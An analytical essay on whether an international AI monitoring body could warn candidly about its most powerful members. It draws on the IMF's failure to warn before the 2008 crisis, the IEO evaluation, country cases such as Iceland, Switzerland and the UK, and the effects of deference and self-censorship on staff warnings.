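# Can an international AI monitoring body give candid warnings about its most powerful members?

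## What the IMF monitors, and what counts as a candid warning

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of 191 countries that lends to governments in financial trouble. It also regularly monitors each member's economy and the world economy for threats to stability, and calls this monitoring surveillance. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF gave few clear warnings about the risks building up in the United States and the United Kingdom, where the crisis began. Its Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), which reviews the IMF's work, later investigated why. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues, 2011; here "the 2011 evaluation") found that shared assumptions, weak analysis and poor internal incentives all contributed, and that political constraints may have too.

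Governments and researchers are designing international bodies to assess the risks of artificial intelligence. Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in the United States or China. An international body would have to judge both countries, and could lose money, information or access if it angered either. The IMF has depended in a similar way on countries it judges for eighty years, and evaluators with access to its internal papers have studied how it dealt with this.

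### Who owns and runs the IMF

Each member pays in a quota, a sum that broadly reflects its weight in the world economy. The quota also determines most of the member's votes. Every country has the same number of basic votes and gets the rest in proportion to its quota (IMF, *How Does the IMF Make Decisions?*, 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) puts the American share of votes at 16.49%. Major decisions need 85% of votes, so the United States can block them alone. By contrast, 23 African countries together held less than 1.5% in 2008, according to the IEO's *IMF Governance*.

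The United States, the IMF's largest member, also has influence through funding. In 2023 the members approved an increase in quotas, which cannot take effect without the United States, and by December 2025 Congress had not authorised the American share. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records that in May 2026 the IMF gave members another six months to agree.

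A member's influence does not depend only on its votes and money. China produced 17.7% of world output in 2024 but ranks third by IMF votes, behind the United States and Japan. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) lists reports that Chinese officials blocked a study by the World Bank, the IMF's sister institution, recommending reform of China's state-owned companies, and pressed Bank officials to improve China's rating in another publication. It also cites research suggesting that American allies get easier terms from such institutions. A powerful member is therefore a state whose money, votes, data or participation the body cannot easily do without.

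Finance ministers and central bank heads sit on the Board of Governors, which usually meets once a year and leaves most business to an Executive Board of 25 Directors. Countries or groups of countries elect the Directors, who meet several times a week and seldom take a formal vote. After a discussion, the chair issues a "summing up" that uses set terms for how many Directors held a view. According to the IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings*, "a few" means two to four Directors and "many" means ten to fifteen. The summing up does not attribute views to particular Directors, so readers cannot tell which government objected to what.

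The Managing Director chairs the Executive Board and heads the staff of about 3,100, who write nearly everything the Directors discuss. Under the IMF's founding treaty, the Managing Director and the staff owe their duty to the IMF alone. The IEO notes that this rule does not cover the Directors, many of whom represent the governments under review. The Directors also appoint the Managing Director for a renewable five-year term. Staff may therefore be formally independent while the Managing Director needs the continued support of the countries they assess.

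### Where a warning can appear

The most regular channel is the Article IV consultation, a review of one member's economy named after an article of the IMF's founding treaty. The IMF's *Factual Statements* describes the steps. Economists visit the country, usually once a year, to collect data and talk to government and central bank officials. They then write a staff report, the Executive Board discusses it, and the government receives a summary of the Board's views. The IMF held 117 of these consultations in the financial year 2023/24, according to its *What We Do*.

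The Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) is more thorough and less frequent. Its teams examine whether a country's financial system could withstand a shock and how well regulators supervise it. The IMF and the World Bank launched the programme in 1999, and until 2010 any member could decline to take part. The IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)* now describes an assessment every five or ten years as mandatory for members whose financial sectors are important to the whole system. It remains voluntary for other members.

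IMF staff publish three flagship reports on the world economy twice a year. The *World Economic Outlook* covers growth and the broad economy, the *Global Financial Stability Report* covers banks and markets, and the *Fiscal Monitor* covers government budgets and debt. Only the first two existed before the 2008 crisis. The Executive Board also holds strictly confidential sessions on world economic and market developments, where staff can raise risks that they would hesitate to print. In addition, the Managing Director gives speeches, and staff prepare notes for the G-7 and G-20 groups of large economies. Technically, the IMF's view is only what the Executive Board endorses, but Lamdany and colleagues also counted the speeches, notes and flagship reports because ministers and the public take them for the IMF's view.

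With so many channels, the IMF can raise a worry in one document and reassure readers in another. Most people take away the headline message, which is the main conclusion rather than the risks listed further down.

An Article IV report carries no penalty. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2022), an earlier edition of the briefing, explains that the pressure to follow IMF advice comes from other members and from financial markets, which can read most of the IMF's analysis. Publication is therefore important, but it depends on the government concerned. When the IMF finished its 2026 review of Georgia, for example, the announcement carried in GBC's *IMF Approves De-Dollarization of Georgia’s Economy* (2026) included the standard line that the authorities "have consented to the publication of the Staff Report". IMF policy also lets officials delete some country-specific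 or market-sensitive material before publication, according to a notice on the IMF's *Biennial Review of the Implementation of the Fund’s Surveillance* (2004).

### Two kinds of AI monitoring body

An international AI monitoring body could be a scientific panel, a group of experts who assess the published evidence and report to governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for climate research, and the United Nations has set up a panel for AI. Such a panel has no right to enter a company or test a model. It can base its conclusions only on what developers and outside researchers have chosen to disclose, but it also has little access that an offended government could take away.

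The monitoring body could instead be an inspector, with a right to test systems, visit sites or demand records. The usual comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material in member states. Inspectors can learn things that nobody has published, but they rely on states and companies to keep giving them access. The IMF is nearer to this second type, since members owe it data and regular consultations. It was a weak example before 2008, when it could not examine a member's financial system in depth without that member's agreement.

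### The five parts of a candid warning

A warning is candid if the body officially states where a risk lies, how likely it is and how severe it would be. The warning must also be prominent, come early enough to act on, and be one the body would make about a weak or a strong member alike.

A warning should name the source of the risk as a specific country, market, company or product. A sentence about the dangers of "innovation" is too vague to investigate. Likelihood and severity let readers rank the risk against others. Neither has to be an exact figure, but an unlikely catastrophe calls for different preparations from a probable nuisance. The *Global Financial Stability Report* fell short on this point before 2008. Lamdany and colleagues found that it had identified many of the relevant risks, but in general terms and without estimating their scale.

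A warning's prominence depends on where it appears, so even a blunt finding can lack it. In their 2026 report on the United States, IMF staff called the country's fiscal path "a growing global stability risk" and projected government debt of 140% of GDP by 2031. In their report on China, they estimated that the currency might be undervalued by 12 to 21%. Mühleisen (2026), a former IMF official, points out in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice* that none of these findings reached the *World Economic Outlook* or the Managing Director's speech ahead of the spring meetings, and thinks the IMF should have publicised them sooner. Staff had named powerful members and put numbers on the problems, so the weakness was in how the IMF publicised the findings.

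A warning is timely if its audience can still do something about the risk. The IMF first analyzed American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) in July 2007, more than six months after the trouble surfaced.

Evenhandedness is harder to check, because checking it means comparing what a body wrote about weak and strong members that ran similar risks. Even a consistent assessor might well warn about large members more often, because trouble in a large economy spreads further. The IMF has long struggled with evenhandedness. The IEO's *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (2014) listed it, along with attention to risks and uncertainty, among the five problems that had come up most often in the office's first 20 evaluations.

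A warning in this sense points out weaknesses that could lead to a crisis, but does not predict when one will come. The IMF did not foresee the 2008 crisis, its timing or its size, and Lamdany and colleagues expressly declined to judge it on that. They asked whether it had identified the weaknesses that left the financial system fragile, and what it told its members about them. This test is fairer but still imperfect, because the evaluators had the benefit of hindsight, as they openly acknowledged, and knew which weaknesses had turned out to matter. A candid warning can therefore be sound even if no crisis follows, though it can also be wrong if the analysis behind it is poor.

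Officials may speak more freely in private, and some details are dangerous to publish because a public remark about a shaky bank can start a run on it. But advice that only the responsible government hears does not help the other countries exposed to the risk, and outsiders cannot check whether strong and weak members get the same treatment. The IMF's confidential Board sessions fall between private advice and public warning, since they reach Directors acting for every member but nobody else. Lamdany and colleagues found that in the years before the crisis, the discussions in these sessions largely matched the IMF's public message.

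A policy prescription is also different from a warning. The Executive Board was prescribing policy in 2026 when it concluded that the United States should "work constructively with trading partners". The staff's sentence about a growing stability risk was a warning to everyone about what might go wrong. A government can accept either and reject the other, and an assessor who is unsure of the remedy can still describe the danger.

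### Two invented statements about AI

Suppose that an inspecting body has tested a model from an imaginary developer called Halden, and that Halden's home state pays a quarter of the body's budget. In December the body opens its public summary with this:

> Halden's newest model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs electricity grids. Its safeguards failed in four of our ten tests. If Halden releases the model in March as planned, we think it more likely than not that criminals will use it to attack a grid within a year. A successful attack could leave several million people without power for days.

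The statement names the company and the model, gives a likelihood and a scale, appears at the top of the summary, and comes three months before release. It includes "within a year" because a likelihood means little without a period. It does not forecast the date of an attack or say whether Halden should delay, add safeguards or do something else. To judge whether the statement is evenhanded, the reader also needs to know whether the body ran the same tests on a developer in a small member state and reported the results just as bluntly. If it did, the statement passes. A scientific panel could have written most of the statement, but only if Halden or an outside tester had already published the test results.

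Now take a second statement:

> Advanced AI may create risks in cybersecurity, biology, employment, fraud, elections and human control over machines, and some of these could be serious. Developers and governments should remain vigilant as capabilities grow.

All of this is true, but it is a bad sign that no developer or government would object to any of it. It gives no source, no likelihood and no scale beyond "serious". Displaying it more prominently would not help, and nobody could judge whether it came in time, because it identifies no specific problem to act on. It treats strong and weak members alike only because it mentions none of them. Its authors also take very little risk, because after almost any accident they can point to the list and say they had mentioned it.

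### Four links between a risk and its audience

Even a well-drafted warning has to reach somebody who can act on it. Staff must detect the risk, state it in a document, publish the document, and get its message heard. The process can fail at any of these four steps, and fixing one does little for the others.

| Link | How it fails | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | Analysts lack the data, or have it and misread it | Access to information, better methods, people who challenge the common view |
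| Stated | Analysts see the risk but soften it or leave it out | Protection and support for staff who raise unwelcome findings |
| Published | Managers or the government concerned delay, cut or withhold the text | Fixed publication dates, limits on what anyone may delete |
| Heard | The finding is public, but buried or contradicted elsewhere | One clear headline message, repeated in speeches and flagship reports |

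The last link is easy to underrate. Before 2008 the *Global Financial Stability Report* contained what Lamdany and colleagues call a "laundry list" of risks, alongside an optimistic overall outlook. Officials got the impression that the IMF was worried only about inflation and about large trade and payments imbalances between countries. More data would not have corrected that impression, because the report already listed the risks.

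Failures at the first three links look the same from outside. A report may contain no warning because analysts saw no problem, because they saw one and kept quiet, or because a manager deleted the warning. To find out which happened, someone has to read the drafts and internal comments and question the people involved. The IMF's evaluators could do this, but only after the crisis. An AI body's founders would have to give someone the same access for its readers to learn why a report contained no warning.

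## What the IMF told its members before 2008

Lamdany and colleagues read the IMF's internal papers and questioned its staff for a report dated 10 January 2011. They concentrated on the period from 2004 to the start of the crisis in mid-2007, and followed some developments into 2008. They examined what the IMF wrote about the world economy, the United States, the United Kingdom, and other countries affected by the crisis. Their list covered 39 countries and the European Union.

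### How the evaluators worked

The team compared the IMF's published reports with its internal memos and reviewers' comments, and with what governments, other international organisations, private analysts and academics had written. It also interviewed officials, Executive Directors, current and former IMF staff, people from private finance, and economists at bodies such as the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Ten outside advisers commented on a draft, including William White, a former BIS economist whom officials often named as one of the few people who had warned of trouble.

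The team checked each question against several independent sources and treated agreement between them as confirmation. When one source disagreed with the rest, the team looked for supporting evidence and discarded the view if it found none. This rule keeps out rumours and personal grudges, but it could also discard true information that only one informant had, which is a problem in a study of how the IMF came to ignore dissent.

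The evaluators acknowledged the influence of hindsight, which affects staff recollections most, because after a crisis staff have reason to remember having had doubts. The dated documents don't have this problem, so they are the study's most reliable evidence.

### The messages by date

In April 2004 the *World Economic Outlook* described the outlook as "among the rosiest" in a decade. That September, the *Global Financial Stability Report* said it was hard to see where a threat to the whole financial system "could come from in the short-term". IMF staff did express concern that year about house prices in Spain, Ireland, Australia and Britain, and milder concern about American ones. But they worried almost entirely about what a fall would do to spending and growth, and very little about what it would do to banks.

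IMF staff worried little about banks, largely because of securitisation. Lenders that once kept mortgages on their books now bundled them into securities and sold them to investors, and staff assumed that the risk went with them. In a notice on its 2005 consultation with the United States, the IMF acknowledged that house prices had risen strongly but said that securitisation had "limited systemic financial sector risks" by spreading the exposure. An Executive Director questioned this in 2006, saying that risk that seemed to have left the banks might not have. IMF staff later concluded that much of the risk had stayed with entities tied to the big banks.

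By April 2006 more American buyers were taking out unusual mortgages, including some that required only interest payments at first and others on which the debt grew over time. House prices would peak three months later. In the flagship reports, IMF staff reasoned that mortgage defaults "have been low historically" and that, with securitisation, the effect of a housing slowdown on the financial sector was "likely to be limited". This reasoning was weak because the default history came mostly from older kinds of loan. IMF financial experts made this point the same year in a background paper for talks on trade and payments imbalances between the United States, China, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the euro area. They wrote that default histories for the new mortgages "were limited" and that banks in several countries were exposed to the American housing market. According to Lamdany and colleagues,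 nobody followed this up. The IMF later proposed a second round of talks, on the financial sector, but too few of the countries concerned supported it.

The IMF gave Britain a similar message. In a February 2006 update of its financial sector assessment, IMF staff noted that British banks relied more on wholesale funding (money borrowed from other institutions rather than from savers). But they concluded that the banking system was "one of the strongest among advanced economies". In the second half of 2007, the Bank of England had to rescue Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended on wholesale funding.

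The IMF also held up American and British finance as an example to others. In 2006 staff told Germany that its banks' profits lagged behind international levels and that "innovation needs to advance further". In 2007 they compared the returns of Canada's conservative banks unfavourably with those of American banks. Staff wanted such countries to remove barriers, some of which later helped to protect them. A senior IMF official admitted to the evaluators that the high profits of American and British banks had been a warning sign.

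New Century, a large American subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007. That month's *World Economic Outlook* still forecast that world growth "will continue to be strong" and said that global risks had declined since the previous September. The *Global Financial Stability Report* was gloomier and said a "disorderly correction" was possible in some markets, but it also described the foundations of financial stability as "strong".

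The IMF first analysed subprime lending in *United States* (2007), its staff report for that year's Article IV consultation, dated 11 July. In a one-page box, staff put subprime loans at 12 to 15% of outstanding American mortgages and about 20% of new ones in 2005–06. They expected defaults to rise as borrowers' interest rates went up, but believed most losses had fallen on investors who had bought the riskiest securities. Their main forecast was a "soft landing", in which growth slows without a recession, and they judged that "systemic risks appear low".

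The report also gives a good account of what could go wrong. The firms that made, bundled and managed the loans earned fees and kept little of the risk, so they had less reason to check borrowers. Calm markets had encouraged investors to borrow heavily and assume they could always sell. If investors became alarmed, hidden weaknesses might be exposed and "major losses in asset values" might follow. But staff gave this danger almost no weight in their growth forecast. The risk of tighter financing conditions pulled their average forecast for 2007 only 0.04 percentage points below the most likely outcome.

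Staff were much bolder about the dollar. The United States was importing far more than it exported, and the IMF had warned for years that foreigners might suddenly stop financing the gap. On the summary page of the July report, staff listed the risk of an abrupt fall in the dollar. They also estimated that it needed to fall another 10 to 30%, and recorded that American officials doubted it was overvalued at all. This comes close to a candid warning, since it was prominent, included a number and contradicted the most powerful member. But it concerned the wrong danger, and when the crisis came investors bought dollars for safety. Since staff were willing to dispute the dollar's value with American officials, fear alone is a poor explanation for what they wrote about banks.

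The Executive Board discussed the report on 27 July. In a note for the meeting, staff described market conditions as "generally supportive" and left their appraisal unchanged. In the published summary of its views, dated 1 August, the Board praised the American financial system's "impressive resilience". Within weeks, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds, and the European Central Bank put €95 billion into the markets.

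IMF staff took a more cautious tone in October 2007, although they still expected the large banks to cope. In April 2008 they finally published an estimate that losses in the financial sector could reach $1 trillion. Senior officials in some advanced economies called it alarmist. By the summer the IMF's managers were reassuring the public again ("the worst news are behind us"), and in July Directors were told in a confidential session that the risk of an extreme financial event had eased. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

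### How the headline cancelled the warnings

In 2004 the *Global Financial Stability Report* said that the longer unjustified asset prices lasted, the more disruptive the correction could be. In 2005 it warned about complacency, complex products built on borrowed money, and a shortage of liquidity, which arises when everyone wants to sell or borrow at once. It called the liquidity problem a major "blind spot".

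Officials told Lamdany and colleagues why these passages had made so little impression. IMF reports usually began with the good news, which set the tone, and then listed the risks without indicating which were likely or urgent. Many officials had time to read only the executive summaries, and many skipped the *Global Financial Stability Report* because it was technical. The IMF's managers based their speeches largely on the more optimistic *World Economic Outlook*.

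Even within the IMF, almost half of the economists surveyed in the departments that write country reports said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*, most often because it gave them no insight into particular countries. A risk that one team described in general terms therefore seldom appeared in the report on the country where it was growing.

Several people inside the IMF objected to the optimism at the time. In spring 2005, one Executive Director said that the staff's favourable assessment "merely describes the calm before the storm". That autumn, an IMF department cautioned that the most damaging bubbles last long enough for almost everyone to believe in a "new paradigm". Most of the staff who reviewed the *Global Financial Stability Report* in 2006, along with the IMF's managers and many Directors, were not convinced by its conclusion that financial innovation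 was making banks "more resilient". But reviewers' comments usually arrived after the drafters had made up their minds, and led to only small changes. Even a 2005 speech by the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, had no visible effect on later flagship reports.

Better editing would have made the risks listed in the IMF's reports easier to find, but it would not have produced a warning, because most of the people who wrote them sincerely believed that the large banks were sound. If they had stated that view in a clear headline, it would still have been wrong.

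### Iceland

Iceland's banking sector grew from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000% by the time of the IMF's 2007 review. At that size, a 5% loss on the banks' assets would equal half a year's national output, more than a small government could easily cover. IMF staff noted how large the banks had become but did not treat it as an urgent problem. They worried instead that the economy was overheating, and they called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". They wrote that the banks appeared "well-placed to withstand significant credit and market shocks".

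Investment banks were already questioning whether Iceland's three largest private banks could survive, and a Board member compared the country to a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund that often relies on borrowed money) because it was borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. Neither view changed the IMF's message. After the 2007 review, Iceland went about six months without a mission chief, the economist who leads the IMF's work on a country. Meanwhile, an internal task force had cited the IMF's recent analysis of Iceland as a useful example for other teams and had also listed the 2006 report on the United States as best practice.

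In August 2008 the IMF issued two documents on Iceland that conflicted. In an update of the country's financial sector assessment, staff relied on stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a chosen shock, and found the system "resilient". They counted the banks' growing deposits from savers abroad as a strength and mentioned only in passing that these savers might withdraw their money. In the Article IV report, staff warned that the economy could face "severe financial strain". Iceland's three main banks failed that October. Lamdany and colleagues blame the contradiction on weak internal governance, since nobody had made the two teams agree on a message.

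Iceland has few votes in the IMF, so the IMF would have risked little by offending it. The IMF still assessed its banks gently, which suggests poor analysis rather than deference to power. But one small country cannot settle the question, and the evaluators also found that staff raised property risks with Ireland that they did not raise with the more powerful United Kingdom.

### Switzerland

In Switzerland, IMF staff found an important part of the problem before the crisis. According to Biagio Bossone's background paper for Lamdany and colleagues, staff told the Managing Director in a memo on 19 March 2007 that the country's two largest banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, "were highly leveraged", meaning that they had borrowed heavily relative to their own capital. The banks were also among the world's ten largest in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The team examining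 the Swiss financial system wanted supervisors to review both banks' capital in depth, watch more closely whether they could raise cash in a crisis, and audit how they managed the risks of their dealings with hedge funds.

The Article IV report came out in April, a month before the financial sector assessment, and had a more cheerful tone. It left out the recommendation to strengthen supervision of the two banks. Instead, it asked supervisors to "keep an ongoing dialogue with the banks" about new capital rules and to continue checking the banks' own risk models. Bossone calls the IMF's voice on the subject "feeble".

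The Executive Board did not make up for this. Some Directors raised concerns about Swiss banks in the years before the crisis, but the chair's summings up omitted them. In the 2006 summing up, the paragraph on the financial sector repeated the previous year's almost word for word.

Swiss officials confirmed in interviews that IMF staff had been frank with them about the two banks. During the talks in early 2007, staff thought the officials were "indifferent" to a sharp drop in Credit Suisse's capital ratios, although the officials denied being complacent. The officials later recalled that nobody had wanted to risk killing the bird that laid the golden eggs. The Swiss government therefore heard a stronger warning than the public or other governments did. Bossone suggests that the report was softer because IMF departments had trouble combining their analyses or had failed to settle a disagreement.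 He does not attribute this to Swiss pressure.

Even the sharper assessment had limits. In its harshest international scenario, the Swiss banks lost their profits but hardly any capital, and UBS and Credit Suisse had run some of the tests on their own models. IMF staff also underestimated how much the two banks could lose on American subprime mortgages. UBS wrote down about $38 billion and ended 2007 with a loss of $4 billion, then lost another $12 billion in the first quarter of 2008. The assessment's timing was partly luck. The previous one was in 2001, and Bossone doubts that the regular consultation would have found the problem on its own.

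### How the evaluators ranked the causes

Lamdany and colleagues write that weak analysis was "at the core" of the IMF's most obvious failures. The analysis was weak partly because of groupthink, the tendency of a cohesive group of similar people to reason within one set of assumptions without challenging them. It also suffered from intellectual capture, in which staff adopted the views of the authorities they were assessing out of respect for their expertise. The methods were also poor, particularly for working out how trouble in banks would affect the wider economy and vice versa.

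| Cause | Weight the evaluators gave it |
|---|---|
| Groupthink, intellectual capture and the belief that a major crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely | Central |
| Weak methods for linking finance to the wider economy | Central |
| Departments working in isolation, unclear responsibility and incentives against dissent | Large |
| Political constraints | Possibly some effect, with self-censorship the likely exception |
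| Lack of data | A problem, but not a core cause |

The evaluators call these weights subjective and acknowledge that the categories overlap, which matters most for politics. Many country economists told the evaluators they doubted that managers would support them in a disagreement with the authorities of a large country. The evaluators put this under internal governance, but it could equally be classed as a political constraint, because the staff feared a conflict with a powerful government. Moving it would raise politics in the ranking without any new evidence. The claim that power mattered little is therefore less well supported than the claim that open pressure mattered less than bad analysis.

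### How the IMF replied

The Executive Board discussed the evaluation on 26 January 2011. The Managing Director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, called the failure to warn "a humbling fact" and broadly endorsed the recommendations, but pointed out that they were very general. He suggested letting outside experts, including known critics, comment on staff reports about the most important economies before the Board discussed them.

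IMF staff accepted that they had failed to warn but disputed much of the explanation for it. They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had considered the dissenting views and judged wrongly, because most of the evidence seemed to favour the mainstream view. They doubted that a more varied staff would have done better, since most financial experts of every background had also missed the crisis. The few people who saw it coming were largely economists with doctorates from American or British universities. The staff's objection has some force, because calling agreement groupthink does not explain why people agreed. It is less persuasive about 2006, when the IMF's own reviewers doubted a central conclusion and it was kept anyway.

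The staff also accused the evaluators of quoting selectively from the reports on the United States and the United Kingdom. The staff are partly right, because the July 2007 report does contain serious warnings about how mortgages were being made and sold. But the phrase "systemic risks appear low" is in the first sentence of the section on the financial system, where a busy official would look first.

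The widest disagreement was over data. Staff argued that they had lacked figures on banks' off-balance-sheet risks and on the links between institutions, and that these figures would have shown whether securitisation was spreading or concentrating risk. Many Directors were also concerned about missing data. Lamdany and colleagues had pointed out that staff produced the $1 trillion estimate of April 2008 without additional access to data. This answers the staff's argument well on the overall size of the danger, but it doesn't show that staff could have told which banks would fail.

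The recommendation that the IMF err more often towards emphasising risks in the most important economies also met resistance. Staff feared that it would encourage routine lists of dangers and more false alarms, and a number of Directors agreed that this could damage the IMF's credibility. Staff called telling powerful governments the truth "exceedingly difficult" for any international agency. They set themselves the minimum standard of doing so in private when financial stability was at stake and a public statement might frighten the markets.

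## Deference to the largest members

Lamdany and colleagues put political constraints near the bottom of their list of causes, but their evidence on power is more mixed than that ranking suggests.

Deference means softening or withholding a judgement because of the standing or power of the party judged. It can explain the IMF's silence only if the IMF depends on its powerful members and those members can penalise it, or its staff, for criticism. Staff must also foresee the penalty and then write softer warnings about powerful members than about weak ones with similar problems.

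The IMF depends on the United States, which can block major decisions and hold up funding. The IMF has much less leverage over the United States. Lombardi and Woods (2016), in *The Politics of Influence*, consider several reasons why IMF surveillance might change what governments do. The simplest is bargaining power, and evidence from countries that depend on aid supports it. A government that needs the IMF's money or approval has a reason to put up with its criticism, but the largest members seldom need either.

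### What powerful governments did

The evaluators asked staff and managers whether the American authorities had pressed them to change their message about the United States. Both said there had been no overt pressure. The evaluation's ten outside advisers reached the same conclusion, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Summary of Views of the Advisory Group* (2010).

By contrast, staff told Lamdany and colleagues that officials in some other large advanced economies were heavy-handed and pushed them to tone down critical messages. One staff member who had worked on a large country said that the final meetings of a visit "were really just negotiation sessions on language". The evaluators do not name the countries, so outsiders cannot compare the pressure with the reports that followed. The advisers said that major countries had also pressed the IMF about its reports on the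 world economy and what it wrote about other countries. A powerful member may therefore weaken warnings in reports that are not about it.

Governments asked the IMF to replace a mission chief or another team member only a few times, but staff across the IMF knew of these cases. There can be good reasons for such a request, such as a clash of personalities or an economist with the wrong skills. But if managers do not explain a removal, some economists will guess that their colleague was removed for being too blunt. The evaluators therefore wanted the IMF to explain these changes openly.

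Powerful members can also influence what staff spend their time on. Many people at the IMF believed that its largest shareholders had driven two initiatives that took up a lot of attention as the crisis approached. One was a June 2007 decision on how to conduct surveillance, which steered staff towards judging whether exchange rates were too high or too low. The other was the IMF's own downsizing in 2008.

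The 2007 decision did visible damage in Latvia. IMF staff had been warning clearly about an overheating economy and weak banks, and had formed a special group to monitor the country. The new emphasis on the exchange rate then caused a rift with Latvian officials just before the crisis. By December 2008, reviews of several countries were badly delayed because the IMF was still debating how to apply the decision. However, the only evidence that large shareholders were behind the decision is a perception that they were, and members could have had honest reasons for wanting more work on exchange rates.

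### What staff expected

Self-censorship is a form of deference that needs no order. Staff soften or omit a finding because they expect someone to penalise them for it or nobody to support them. The evaluators judged self-censorship a significant factor even where no government had applied overt pressure.

Many staff members doubted that managers would support them, and also believed there were limits to how critical they could be of the largest shareholders. "You're owned by these governments," one said. A senior staff member called the departments that write country reports "unduly captured" by the countries they covered. According to staff, analysts worked to "justify" what the authorities already wanted to do, because everyone's priority was to get on well with the authorities.

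One of these departments surveyed its own economists in October 2009 about what had gone wrong. One respondent wrote that there had been "no courage to take on countries, especially G7". Another asked for "ruthless truth telling" applied to all countries rather than a few. These are individual comments, written after the crisis by people who had reason to blame the system around them.

The complaint predates the crisis, however, so hindsight can't fully explain it. In 1995, an internal report on the IMF's surveillance of Mexico, which had just had a currency crisis, found that staff habitually tried to anticipate what managers and the Executive Board would accept. In 1999, outside evaluators recommended that managers make clear they would back staff who gave frank advice. Ten years later, economists were still asking for that support.

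Officials told Lamdany and colleagues that staff occasionally gave them sensitive messages in private conversation rather than in print, to avoid setting off the crisis they feared. A few of these officials admitted they could not remember what staff had said, since the only written record was the mission's concluding statement. Giving warnings this way avoids offending anyone, but the warnings may be forgotten after the meeting.

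Self-censorship leaves little evidence because nobody gives an order and the economist often never writes the criticism down. Interviews are the main source, but people may exaggerate their fears to excuse a mistake or hide them out of embarrassment. A better test is to compare what staff wrote about a powerful country with what they wrote about a weaker one.

### Ireland and the United Kingdom

The same unit in the IMF's European Department covered Ireland and the United Kingdom. Both countries had property booms, and their banks faced many of the same risks. Staff warned that Ireland's financial system was exposed to an overheated property market. For the United Kingdom, they discussed how a fall in house prices might affect consumer spending but not how it might affect the banks.

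The same unit connected property prices to banks for Ireland, so it is harder to blame a missing method or a department that worked in isolation. One plausible remaining difference is that the United Kingdom was far more powerful than Ireland.

Staff may instead have trusted London's regulators more because they were famous and the city was a global financial centre. Ireland also got a better description of the danger than the United Kingdom did, but not a candid warning. In a mid-2006 update of Ireland's financial sector assessment, IMF staff called the outlook for the financial system "positive" and counted the banks' varied sources of wholesale funding as a strength.

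Spanish regulators made banks set aside more money against future losses while lending was growing fast. The IMF praised this policy, but its staff did not suggest it to Ireland or the United Kingdom. Deference could explain why they did not press it on the United Kingdom, but it hardly explains why they did not mention it to Ireland. The omission looks more like a failure to pass on lessons from one country to another.

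Many governments had already concluded that the IMF was not evenhanded. In an earlier survey by the evaluation office, 86% of respondents from large emerging markets said that surveillance served the interests of the "largest IMF shareholders". Officials complained that when large and small countries had obviously similar weaknesses, the IMF gave the large ones the benefit of the doubt. These officials had their own reasons to resent criticism, but IMF teams admitted that they were more comfortable presenting hard-hitting analysis to emerging markets and smaller advanced economies.

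The outside advisers put more weight on deference than the evaluators did. They noted a general unwillingness at the IMF to challenge governments in advanced economies and large emerging markets, and thought this could explain several of the evaluation's findings, including the IMF's contradictory advice to countries with similar problems.

### Why the Vulnerability Exercise left out rich countries

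After the financial crises of the 1990s, the IMF began checking emerging economies systematically for signs of trouble. In 2001 it launched the Vulnerability Exercise, in which several departments worked together to rate each country's weaknesses in different parts of its economy. The results helped staff sharpen their warnings.

The exercise worked fairly well. Using data from September 2007, staff gave a medium or high rating to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF rescue programme. That result is less impressive if staff also gave those ratings to many countries that stayed out of trouble.

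The IMF's reviews of countries' vulnerability to crisis did not cover advanced economies. Some senior staff and Executive Directors had suggested including them as early as 2003–04, and several advanced economies had suffered serious financial crises not long before. Lamdany and colleagues could not fully establish why the IMF left them out. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments they were on the list. Most staff also thought a crisis in a rich country was unlikely, so the discomfort would have seemed pointless.

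The IMF finally launched a version for advanced economies in 2009. Staff tested it on data that had been available in 2006 and found that it would have rated the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as at high risk of crisis in 2007. This result overstates how well the method predicts crises, because its designers already knew which countries had gone into crisis. Even so, if the IMF had launched it earlier, somebody might have had to explain why the United States should be exempt from tests that the IMF applied to poorer countries.

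This case also shows that deference can affect what staff detect as well as what they write, which makes it hard to distinguish from honest error. If staff avoid examining a powerful country because it would be awkward, they produce no finding that anyone needs to suppress, and they can later say truthfully that they saw no serious danger.

### Where the IMF did criticise its largest member

IMF staff sometimes came into conflict with the United States. They disputed the dollar's value and repeatedly urged Washington to cut its budget deficit, a step they expected to narrow the trade gap.

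In 2006 one of the IMF's own departments found that the US current account deficit closely followed household saving and investment, and had little relation to the government's budget. Staff concerned only with pleasing Washington could have used this finding to stop criticizing the budget. They kept criticizing it, although their own evidence did not support the criticism very well, and paid little attention to household borrowing. Examining that borrowing would have led them towards mortgages.

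According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's summary, the advisers recognised a wider pattern in which the IMF seemed more willing to challenge governments on budgets than on monetary and financial policy. IMF economists knew public finance well but were in awe of the central banks' expertise, so they may have felt more confident challenging budgets. Governments may also find it easier to tolerate a familiar complaint about borrowing than the suggestion that their banks are unsafe.

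The same division of subjects appears in the IMF's recent work. Mühleisen's article for the Atlantic Council quotes the 2026 staff report on the United States, which said that tariffs "represent a negative supply shock to the U.S. economy". In the report on China, staff flagged "unwarranted industrial policy" as a source of the country's trade imbalances. Both passages are blunt about the most powerful countries in AI, but they deal with trade, spending and exchange rates, subjects on which the IMF has argued with its members for decades.

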